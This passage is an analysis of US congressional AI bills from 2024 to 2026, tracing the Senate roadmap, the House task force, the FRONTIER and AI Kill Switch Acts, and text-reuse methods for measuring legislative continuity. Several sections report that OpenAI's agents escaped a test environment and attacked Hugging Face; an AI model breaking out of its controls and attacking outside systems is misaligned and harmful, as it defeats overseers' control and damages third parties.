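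The Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers areas of consensus for the Senate to consider "in the 118th Congress and beyond", not a bill. In a section on safeguarding against AI risks, the senators asked committees to work out when the law should require developers to test a model before release. Elsewhere they noted that experts disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and base a policy on the answers. These are sensible questions, but the senators mostly left them for others to answer.

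### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the House task force in February 2024. It had 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, was co-chair. The task force consulted more than 100 experts.

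Summaries of the 253-page report disagree about how many recommendations it makes. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes the task force's own count of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The law firm Steptoe gives the same number of findings but 85 recommendations.

The 15 chapters in Steptoe's outline cover subjects such as privacy, farming, health care and small businesses, and none is about catastrophic risk. The report's general principles include protecting people against AI risks and harms, but also an incremental approach and a "sectoral" structure, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own industries. The task force found little evidence for restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify, and advised Congress to keep monitoring the risks.

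An aide drafting a bill on frontier AI in 2026 would have found good background in both documents, along with the names of members interested in the subject, but very little text to copy into the bill.

### From the report to the June draft

On 27 April 2026, 16 months after the task force's report, Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, including bills that other members had already filed. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) describes it as carrying out many of the task force's recommendations. The act would promote voluntary standards, fund research and education, support whistleblowers and give victims of deepfakes stronger legal remedies. It is the most direct case of carry-over into legislation, since the same two members led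 both the task force and the bill and said openly that the bill came from the task force's work.

Obernolte's next proposal was much more ambitious. On 4 June he and a different partner, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page discussion draft, which is a bill published for comment before it is filed. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has four titles, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The last three contain many ideas from the task force report and the April package.

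For the frontier title, Obernolte and Trahan instead adapted state legislation. The title would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to audits by licensed private "independent verification organisations". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, found these rules remarkably similar in scope to the frontier AI laws in California and New York and to a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed, which also required outside audits. He thought that the draft "differs wildly" from the 2024 report in many ways. State legislators had done much of the preparation on the risks that matter most to AI safety researchers while Congress was paying little attention.

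Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. Of the six, only Obernolte and Franklin had served on the task force. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) places Trahan on it too, but the membership list from Lieu's office does not include her. Franklin said the draft built on the task force's work, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

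Lieu was not among the six. He is one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic Commission on AI, which Jeffries set up. The commission came out against the draft within hours. The partnership that produced the 2024 report also produced the April package, but it did not extend to the main proposal on frontier AI.

### How the draft became the FRONTIER Act

A single bill on all these subjects would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills. It is unclear how many there were. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gives 11 both as the number that the House Science Committee approved in July and as the total for all the committees. These cannot both be right, because the safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had not approved them. It is safest to conclude that the Science Committee approved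 the bills within its remit, mostly on research and technology programmes, and that there were at most 11 of these.

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with the same five colleagues as cosponsors. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
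|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (no test of size) | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a risk plan, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also keep a verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough |

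The second and third rows differ because a compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, while a verification organisation must decide whether those promises reduce the risk enough. Under the bill, mitigation is enough if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is hard to judge for a new model, and auditors could easily disagree.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and in court.

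By mid-September 2026, none of the bills from the June draft had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its remit, but lists no later action. Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

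The timetable is tight because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will expire. The Science Committee's approvals will also lapse, so the next Congress's committee will have to vote again, even on identical text. The drafts, the public comments and the experience of the aides who stay will remain. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act who return can reintroduce it, and the Democrats among them may be better placed to do so after their party's gains in the November election.

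### What became of the recommendations

The 2024 column below follows Steptoe's summary of the House report. The June draft provided most of the 2026 provisions.

| Subject | 2024 recommendation | 2026 provision | Outcome by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and standards | Continue federal research, support the evaluation of AI and strengthen standards work | Shared testbeds, a national research resource and a legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Science Committee approved its share of the bills; no floor vote |
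| Education | Invest in AI education in schools, colleges and job training | Grants, scholarships and community college centres | No floor vote |
| Open models | Keep monitoring the risks | GAO study of the security of model weights and open-source software | No floor vote |
| Synthetic content | Support ways to identify it and help victims | Detection and labelling tools in the June draft; remedies for deepfake victims in the April package | No floor vote |
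| State laws | Study existing AI rules in each sector | A three-year bar on state rules for building models, which the FRONTIER Act narrows to catastrophic risk | No committee vote on the FRONTIER Act |
| Copyright | Clarify intellectual property law | None in the June draft | No successor |

In the first four rows, members recommended support for something and later wrote programmes to provide it. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration renamed it, but Congress has never formally authorised it. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the June draft would do so and authorise $100 million a year for three years.

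In the row on state laws, only the subject is the same. The task force wanted Congress to study the question, and about 18 months later its chair proposed an answer that would presumably have needed such a study to justify it.

Copyright was a major theme of the 2024 report and still a White House priority in 2026, so forgetting does not explain its omission. Zweifel-Keegan also noted that the draft left out discrimination by AI systems. The report had covered that topic, but Republicans had since turned against it. The knowledge was still there but the politics had changed, so better record-keeping would not have saved the recommendation.

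The Senate roadmap has had less visible effect. Its proposal to authorise and fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers, reappears in the June draft, which is a House bill. BABL AI's *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* describes the $32 billion target as still "aspirational" in summer 2025. The FRONTIER Act, also a House bill, partly addresses testing before release. Developers would have to publish their risk assessments when they deploy a model but would not need the government's permission. No House bill clearly takes up the request to estimate the danger of artificial general intelligence. The closest provision, in the June draft, would require the Center to monitor progress toward "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence".

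One likely reason for the difference is that Obernolte kept working on the House proposals himself, while the senators handed theirs to committees. Schumer lost control of the Senate's agenda when Republicans took the majority in January 2025. Joel Burke, the technology fellow who worked on the Insight Forums, had also left Rounds's office by July 2024. The four senators who wrote the roadmap were all still in office in 2026, but it made more than 80 requests to other people, and someone needed to follow up on them.

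### July 2026 as a test of readiness

Kingdon's theory predicts that when a crisis opens a policy window, members will take up existing proposals. The attack on Hugging Face is an unusually clean test, because two House bills on dangerous AI appeared on the same day, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They were the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, the latter from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

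The Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to act after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobeyed. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as addressing the Hugging Face attack, so a reader could reasonably assume that Lieu wrote the bill in response.

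He did not. House drafts carry a printed time stamp, which can be compared with the dates of the attack and its disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Stamp on the Great American AI Act draft |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Stamp on the AI Kill Switch Act, at 1:07 p.m. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
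| 21 July | OpenAI's disclosure; date in the file name of the FRONTIER Act summary |
| 22 July | Stamp on the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July | Members introduce both bills |

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was therefore finished a week before OpenAI knew what had happened, and the incident gave the sponsors a news story for a bill they already had. The stamp also includes what appears to be a version number, 13, so work on the bill had probably been under way for some time. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June.

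*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from the June draft, and the definitions support this. Of the 22 terms defined in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), 17 have a counterpart in the draft, though shared wording is only one measure of continuity. Both versions count more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, as catastrophic.

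The main addition is the emergency orders, which had no section of their own in the June draft. Trahan's office already described them in detail in the summary dated 21 July, including the time limits and the appeal court. That detail likely took more than a day to work out, so the drafters probably started before OpenAI's disclosure, though they may have known about the attack from Hugging Face.

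They had another reason to want this power. In his press release, Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like an attempt to limit the White House's improvised restrictions as well as rogue AI.

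The evidence shows that the texts of both bills were ready, but not which aide, fellow or lobbyist wrote them. The stamps identify the sponsors' files, and the public documents credit no outside drafter. Five advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, gave statements supporting the Kill Switch Act. They must have known about the bill in advance, but their support does not show that they helped write it. Zweifel-Keegan reported a rumour that Obernolte had discussed the priorities of the June draft with the White House.

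### A ready bill and no vote

Kingdon's theory predicted readiness well. Two offices had bill text available within days of the attack, and neither had to start from scratch. But by mid-September, two months after the attack, neither bill had reached the floor.

In August 2026, Lieu said Congress had to pass his bill that year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). On 16 September, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, joined 106 colleagues in asking Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Liccardo told Saxena that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor".

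In Signé's terms, the attack opened the agenda window but not the decision window. It made it easy to connect a problem to a proposal, but it did not give the sponsors a committee hearing, floor time or a president willing to sign. Even before the attack, many observers doubted that the June draft could get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A third or fourth draft bill ready in July would probably have made little difference.

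### Should Congress draft for the next shock?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued in December 2026 for drafting bills in advance. He thinks a strong AI law would face a presidential veto, which Congress can override only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He guesses that Congress will find those votes only after another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. That event might be an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use or disables critical infrastructure, or an AI system that nobody can fully shut down.

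Wiblin argues that if politicians may soon be 10 or 100 times more willing to act, many people should prepare for that moment and write excellent legislation "while there's still time to think carefully". He thinks some people should still work on today's bills, because those bills are useful and the work builds experience and relationships. In the meantime, he says, Congress can, for example, hold hearings and attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, like the annual defence bill.

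Wiblin makes Kingdon's argument, but he also expects the politics after a severe shock to be quite different. Existing proposals try to improve safety while interfering with AI companies as little as possible, but an angry public may want interference. He expects many more legislators to be involved, most of whom will know less about AI. They will need a message simple enough to explain to voters, and he guesses it will be "ban superintelligence". A 269-page framework negotiated in calmer times might then look too timid and too complicated to be of any use.

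An incident may also fall outside a bill's wording. The Kill Switch Act was finished before its drafters knew about the incident that made it famous. It defines a "covered incident" as one that happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not cover the attack. Lieu could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment by the time they broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue the opposite.

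The bill also covers companies that sell access to their technology and earn at least $500 million a year from it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the escaped model as pre-release, and a model that nobody can buy yet has no revenue. A court might read "technology" broadly enough to include it, but the sponsors evidently had deployed systems in mind. The FRONTIER Act covers this case more clearly because it explicitly includes internal use and treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident.

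Thresholds also go out of date. Both bills sensibly let officials revise them by regulation, but the FRONTIER Act allows them only to raise the computing threshold. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress will have to amend the law to lower it. A drafter who expects a bill to wait several years for passage should allow for changes in both directions.

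These are mostly arguments for revisiting a draft often, not against writing one. A few amendments could fix the problem with testing in the Kill Switch Act, and finding such a problem in an existing text is much easier than writing a whole bill in the weeks after an attack. The stronger objection is that a ready bill may pass simply because it is ready, even if it is the wrong response. If the next shock is an AI-caused pandemic, nobody can know today whether it will call for a shutdown order, controls on laboratory supplies or something else. Members could reduce that danger by keeping separate texts on incident reporting, emergency powers and audits and choosing among them once they know what went wrong, though someone in their offices would still have to remember what each text was for.

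## Reintroduced bills and copied text as evidence of continuity

An old draft bill is useful when attention to an issue peaks again only if somebody still has it and knows how to change it. Congress publishes its bills, so anyone can easily check whether a draft was kept by comparing the 2026 text with the 2024 text. Political scientists call this kind of shared wording text reuse, and they can measure it across thousands of bills. Text reuse is good evidence that somebody kept a document, but much weaker evidence that anybody still understood it.

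### Scoring the overlap

A researcher first removes punctuation, page headers and tables of contents from both texts and converts them to lowercase, so that new formatting does not look like new wording. A program then cuts each text into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. An eight-word sentence has four such sequences, starting at its first, second, third and fourth words.

Suppose bill A has 20 different five-word sequences, bill B has 25, and they share 15. Together they have 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 different sequences. The Jaccard score is the number of shared sequences divided by this total, here 15/30 = 0.5. But 15 of A's 20 sequences (75%) are still in B, and 15 of B's 25 (60%) come from A.

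The Jaccard score is the right measure for judging whether two texts are versions of the same bill, such as a House bill and its Senate companion. It is a poor guide to how much of a small bill survived after members folded it into a large one. If B grew to 400 sequences and still contained the same 15, the Jaccard score would fall to about 0.04, although 75% of A would survive. The 60% figure helps estimate how much of B an office could take from the old file and how much it had to write.

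The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) defines a "testbed", a facility for testing AI and other technologies, in 38 words. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same 38 words and inserts "virtual or otherwise" after the eighth. When the two definitions are compared by five-word sequences, 30 of the original 34 remain (88%) and the Jaccard score is 0.73. With ten-word sequences, only 21 of 29 remain (72%), although the edit is the same. Scores from studies that use different sequence lengths are therefore not comparable.

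### Finding copied passages in a whole Congress

*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, by Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), is the best-known study of text reuse in Congress. They looked for ideas in new laws that had first appeared in other bills, most of which had failed. They defined a policy idea narrowly, as wording that gives legal authority by stating what a government, company or citizen may or must do. They compared bills section by section, because a section is supposed to contain a single proposal.

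They collected 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills introduced in the 111th Congress (2009–10). These contained 119,704 different sections, which made about 7.2 billion possible pairs. To reduce the number, their program ignored ten-word sequences that occurred more than 100 times and kept only pairs of sections that shared at least five of the remaining sequences. That left about 1.6 million pairs.

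The program then aligned the passages in each pair with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which geneticists developed for comparing DNA and proteins. It finds the stretch where two sections match best and ignores the text before and after. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatched one subtracts 1. An insertion subtracts 5 points, plus half a point for every extra character, so a drafter who adds a phrase to a copied sentence lowers the score only a little. By these rules, the two testbed definitions would score about 565 because of the insertion, compared with 580 for a perfect match.

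High scores can be misleading, because many bills contain the same standard clauses on reports, commissions and funding. Wilkerson and his colleagues used human judgements to separate this boilerplate from policy ideas. Three people labelled 3,400 aligned passages involving the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found a shared policy idea in about 16% of them. The researchers used the labels to train a program that removes boilerplate and to choose a minimum score of 1,046 for the remaining passages. An exact copy must be at least 523 characters long to reach that score, so the testbed definition would be too short to count by itself.

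In tests, this procedure found 97% of the passages that human readers had identified as shared ideas, but only 65% of the passages it selected were shared ideas. Most of the mistakes were boilerplate that the program had failed to filter out. The researchers improved the filter before producing their main results, but still warned about false positives.

### What survives when a bill fails

Wilkerson and colleagues matched 312 of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections to 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law themselves. One section, which gives nursing mothers breaks at work and a private place to express milk, closely follows bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney. Maloney had worked on the subject for several Congresses.

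This kind of work sometimes survived changes of party control. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, had been interested in nursing homes since he chaired the Senate's aging committee from 1997 to 2000. Democrats used language from his nursing home bill in their health law and kept it after he announced that he would vote against the law. In the 111th Congress, minority Republicans sponsored only 8.7% of the substantial bills that became law, but they sponsored about 21% of the House bills and 22% of the Senate bills whose ideas ended up in later laws.

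LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* calls bills that pass inside other bills "hitchhikers" and suggests that members may judge them more on their merits because they are less visible. Because of hitchhikers, a list of reintroduced AI bills will miss some of what was carried over. An old proposal may now be a few pages of a large package, like the 269-page House draft of June 2026, and only the survival percentage would reveal it.

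Similar methods work on state bills. *Text as Policy* uses text reuse to measure how similar two state proposals are, and runs three tests of the results against independent evidence. But two drafters can propose the same policy in different words. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) compares how well Smith-Waterman and a trained language model sort pairs of bill sections into categories such as clear match, same topic with a different idea, and different topic. The language model was more accurate on every measure.

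That makes a language model the better tool for tracking ideas, but identical wording is better evidence of continuity. Two offices can come up with the same AI testing programme independently, but a shared run of 80 unusual words almost certainly has a common source.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced S. 4178 in April 2024 with Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. She chaired the Senate Commerce Committee at the time, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global*. The committee replaced the whole text with a substitute and reported the bill on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended and the bill died.

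The same four senators reintroduced it as S. 3952 on 26 February 2026. By then Republicans controlled the Senate and Cantwell was the committee's senior Democrat, so Young, an Indiana Republican, became the lead sponsor. Because the group was bipartisan, its members could exchange roles and keep the bill with people who already knew it.

The 2026 version starts from the committee substitute, so the senators kept the results of the committee's bargaining as well as their original idea.

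| Provision | April 2024 | Committee substitute, December 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Time allowed to set it up | 1 year | 90 days | 90 days |
| Listed functions | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| What its guidance should promote | "Safe" development and use | "Reliable and secure" development and use | "Secure" development and use |
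| AI incidents | Help agencies track harmful incidents and share data with allies | No equivalent function | A toolkit for cybersecurity incidents involving AI |

The reintroduced bill keeps most of the substitute's text. Section 102, on a testing programme run with the national laboratories, is almost word for word the same, except for a new requirement to hold a hackathon. The senators kept all seven of the institute's functions, with small changes, and added ten more, including examining safeguards against using AI to develop chemical or biological threats. The contents list still includes a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows, but not one that would have prohibited certain policies on the use of AI.

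The missing provision on incidents was only a few lines long, but it was important. The original bill would have had the institute develop voluntary ways for agencies to track harm from AI systems. The committee removed this provision in 2024, and the senators did not restore it in 2026. The new toolkit helps people respond to cyber incidents but does not require anyone to keep a record of AI failures in general. After the Hugging Face attack, an aide who knew only the 2026 text would not have known that the Senate already had a draft provision on tracking incidents. The old text is still public in the deleted part of the committee's bill, but an aide would have to know to look there.

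### Two mistakes in the copied text

The 2026 bill also shows how people can copy text without checking it properly. Section 121 calls for a report from the comptroller general. In the 2024 substitute, the third and last item required in the report was recommendations based on the first two. The 2026 drafters added two items before the recommendations, making them item five, but based them on items one to five, so the fifth item refers to itself.

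That mistake is harmless, but another one could change policy. Under the 2024 substitute, the White House science office was to give priority to data that private companies were unlikely to fund, and to pick 20 such datasets. In 2026 the drafters inserted a new category, data from federally funded research, and moved the old one down a line. The instruction to pick 20 datasets still refers to the old line number, so it now covers the new category. This looks like an accident, though the senators could have intended it.

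The Senate had issued a corrected printing of the bill by then, and it still contains both references. In a text reuse program, the passage on datasets would count as strong evidence of continuity because nearly every word is the same.

### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, led the 2023 House version, H.R. 5077, and retired when the 118th Congress ended. Two of her cosponsors, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, introduced a new version, H.R. 2385, on 26 March 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025), less than three months into the new Congress and during the quiet period between the two peaks.

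The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) describes the reintroduced bill's text as similar to the earlier version, with one new section. The House Science Committee approved an amended substitute for the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). The bill then had 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors.

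Martin Heinrich, Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced the 2023 Senate bill, S. 2714. The same four senators reintroduced it on 29 April 2026, more than a year after the House version, as ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reports.

This bill depends less than most on what congressional staff remember. A task force set up by Congress designed the resource, and the National Science Foundation has run a pilot since early 2024. A new aide can read the task force's plan or ask the people running the pilot how it works. The incident-tracking clause in Cantwell's 2024 bill had no similar plan or pilot behind it, which may be one reason nobody restored it.

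### Were the same aides still there?

Bills name their sponsors but not the aides who worked on them, so the text of a reintroduced bill doesn't show whether the same aides were still there. As a rough estimate based on the usual turnover among Senate legislative assistants, one who worked on the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 had about a 43% chance of holding the same job when the bill was reintroduced 22 months later. If each of the four senators had one such assistant, and the assistants left independently, the chance that at least one remained was about 89%.

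The gap for the Senate's CREATE AI Act was longer, at nearly three years. The corresponding figures are about 28% for any one assistant and 73% for at least one of four. Both are probably a little high, because departures bunch around elections. Joel Burke, Rounds's technology fellow in 2023, had certainly left by then.

For each bill, therefore, at least one aide who knew it had probably stayed. But the person who edited the 2026 text of the Future of AI Innovation Act had quite possibly never worked on the 2024 text, which would fit the mistakes in the cross-references.

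### State and federal definitions

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors adapted state legislation, which is clearer from the bill's definitions than from a count of shared words. The comparison below is with SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
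| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same numbers |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| What developers report | "Critical safety incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable in any case |

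An arbitrary number can be better evidence of where a definition came from than a long paragraph of ordinary legal language. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion would barely affect a Jaccard score because they take up only a few words. But two drafters are unlikely to have picked both numbers independently, because there is no natural reason to choose 50 rather than 40 or 100.

Small differences in wording can also matter more than large ones. California requires a report on a loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that clause probably would not have covered the attack. The federal bill has no such limit, so its drafters evidently thought about what the state law should do and didn't just copy it.

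### Who kept the wording?

The people who preserved a text need not work for its sponsor. They may have been drafting lawyers in the U.S. Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel. The Senate draft of April 2024 has the code BAG24530, the Senate substitute has BAG24D82, and the electronic file of the 2026 bill has BAG26179. The first two digits match the years, and the letters may well be a drafter's initials. If so, the same lawyer handled all three texts, and the most lasting knowledge of this bill could belong to someone with no say over its policy.

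There is some evidence that the sponsors' offices kept files too. Cantwell's 2026 press release, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads*, issued by the Senate Commerce Committee, reuses the opening of her 2024 release almost word for word. Lawyers in the drafting office don't write press releases, so somebody on her staff must have found the old one. But a new press secretary could have quickly copied it from the committee's website. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, uses much the same language but leaves "civil society" out of the list of partners.

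Outside groups could also have kept the text. SeedAI, a nonprofit, endorsed both reintroduced bills. Its founder, Austin Carson, praised Young and Cantwell for their "continued leadership" on the Future of AI Innovation Act in a collection of supporting statements from the Office of Senator Todd Young. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists SeedAI as a supporter, along with an engineers' association and a technology industry group. These endorsements show that the groups followed the bills, but they don't show that the groups drafted them.

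The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter on pausing AI, compared the committee substitute clause by clause with H.R. 9497, a House bill on a similar body, in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It noted that the Senate text requires "the Director" to set up the proposed institute without saying which director, and recommended clarifying this. The 2026 bill uses the same words, but that doesn't show whether its drafters knew of the comment. Perhaps nobody in the four offices did. But a well-informed drafter might have read the comment and rejected it, because the section would become part of an existing law on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where "the Director" already means the head of that agency.

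Both texts may also have copied from a third source. Each version of the Future of AI Innovation Act defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and "adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks". Researchers at Stanford University used almost exactly those words when they introduced the term in 2021. Two bills can both borrow this definition even if their drafters have never heard of each other. Researchers studying continuity should therefore remove such phrases along with the boilerplate.

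Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that text reuse cannot establish causality and that their claims about influence relied partly on other evidence. Some evidence of this kind would be easy to collect for AI bills. House and Senate pay records could show whether the aides from 2024 were still in the sponsors' offices in 2026. Confirming what the drafting codes mean would show how much of the continuity came from the Office of the Legislative Counsel. *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a dissertation, matches the wording of testimony at congressional hearings with later bills. Comparing AI bills with think tank reports or published model bills in the same way could identify outside sources.

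Private drafts are much harder to trace. In 2023 the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott asked congressional aides to keep his licensing proposal off the public internet, and Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. A researcher would so have to interview the aides and lawyers involved, preferably before they change jobs. The most useful question would be why a particular clause changed. Someone who can explain why the committee removed incident tracking in 2024 has kept some of the expertise behind the bill, which a copy of the text alone would not show.

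## The Congressional AI Caucus and changes of party control

Members who want to keep working on a subject across committees and parties usually form a caucus, a voluntary group with a shared interest. The House has had one on AI since 2017 and the Senate since 2019. Both existed before the first peak of attention to AI and lasted through the lull that followed.

### What a caucus has to work with

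A caucus can hold briefings, invite experts and endorse bills. It cannot amend a bill, schedule a vote or compel anyone to testify, because those powers belong to committees and party leaders. According to *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (Eckman 2023), a House caucus also cannot have its own office or accept money, goods or services from outside groups, and it must register again in every new Congress. The Senate does not register caucuses.

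A caucus has no employees, so aides in members' personal offices do its work on top of their other duties. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organization Handbook* (2023), these aides may not put the caucus's name first on a business card.

Some House groups once had more generous access to House resources, but the House abolished their special status in January 1995, when Republicans took control. Since 2015, large caucuses have been able to pool money for aides' salaries, though only 11 groups could do so in 2021–22. Under the 2023 rules, a caucus needs shared employees from at least 30 members' offices to qualify.

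Eckman counts 820 informal groups across both chambers in 2021–22, up from 201 twenty years earlier. Some observers think there are now so many that each one matters less.

### The leaders so far

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the House AI Caucus in May 2017. It had no clear legislative agenda, which Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) called rare for a caucus. Delaney mainly wanted to educate his colleagues.

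| Congress | Democratic leaders | Republican leaders | Who left at the end, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | John Delaney | Pete Olson | Delaney gave up his seat to run for president |
| 116th (2019–20) | Jerry McNerney | Pete Olson | Olson retired |
| 117th (2021–22) | Jerry McNerney; Anna Eshoo (vice chair) | Anthony Gonzalez; Michael McCaul (vice chair) | McNerney retired; Gonzalez did not run again after voting to impeach Donald Trump |
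| 118th (2023–24) | Anna Eshoo; Don Beyer (vice chair) | Michael McCaul; Jay Obernolte (vice chair) | Eshoo retired |
| 119th (2025–26) | Don Beyer, Doris Matsui | Michael McCaul, Jay Obernolte | McCaul is retiring |

Nobody in the table lost the post because their party lost the House, although control of the House changed in January 2019 and January 2023. The caucus had leaders from both parties, so at least one was always in the majority. Olson predicted in GovCIO Media's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* that the caucus's work would "survive the elections coming up next November", and it did, although he had retired by then.

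The vice chairs, Eshoo and McCaul, mattered more than they probably seemed to when the co-chairs, McNerney and Gonzalez, appointed them (*Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*). Both co-chairs left the House in January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Without vice chairs, the caucus would have had no experienced leader at the start of the busiest two years in its history.

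Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate caucus. Portman retired in January 2023 after complaining of partisan gridlock, and Mike Rounds replaced him as co-chair. Heinrich has been a co-chair throughout, making him the longest-serving leader of either caucus.

### What the leaders passed on

The House caucus kept its mission statement. The Office of Rep. John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress* gives the caucus's goal as informing policymakers about the effects of AI and making sure that innovation benefits Americans "as fully as possible". The same sentence, with one extra comma, was on the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus website in 2026. This is weak evidence of expertise, since anyone can copy a sentence, and the mission statement does not mention safety.

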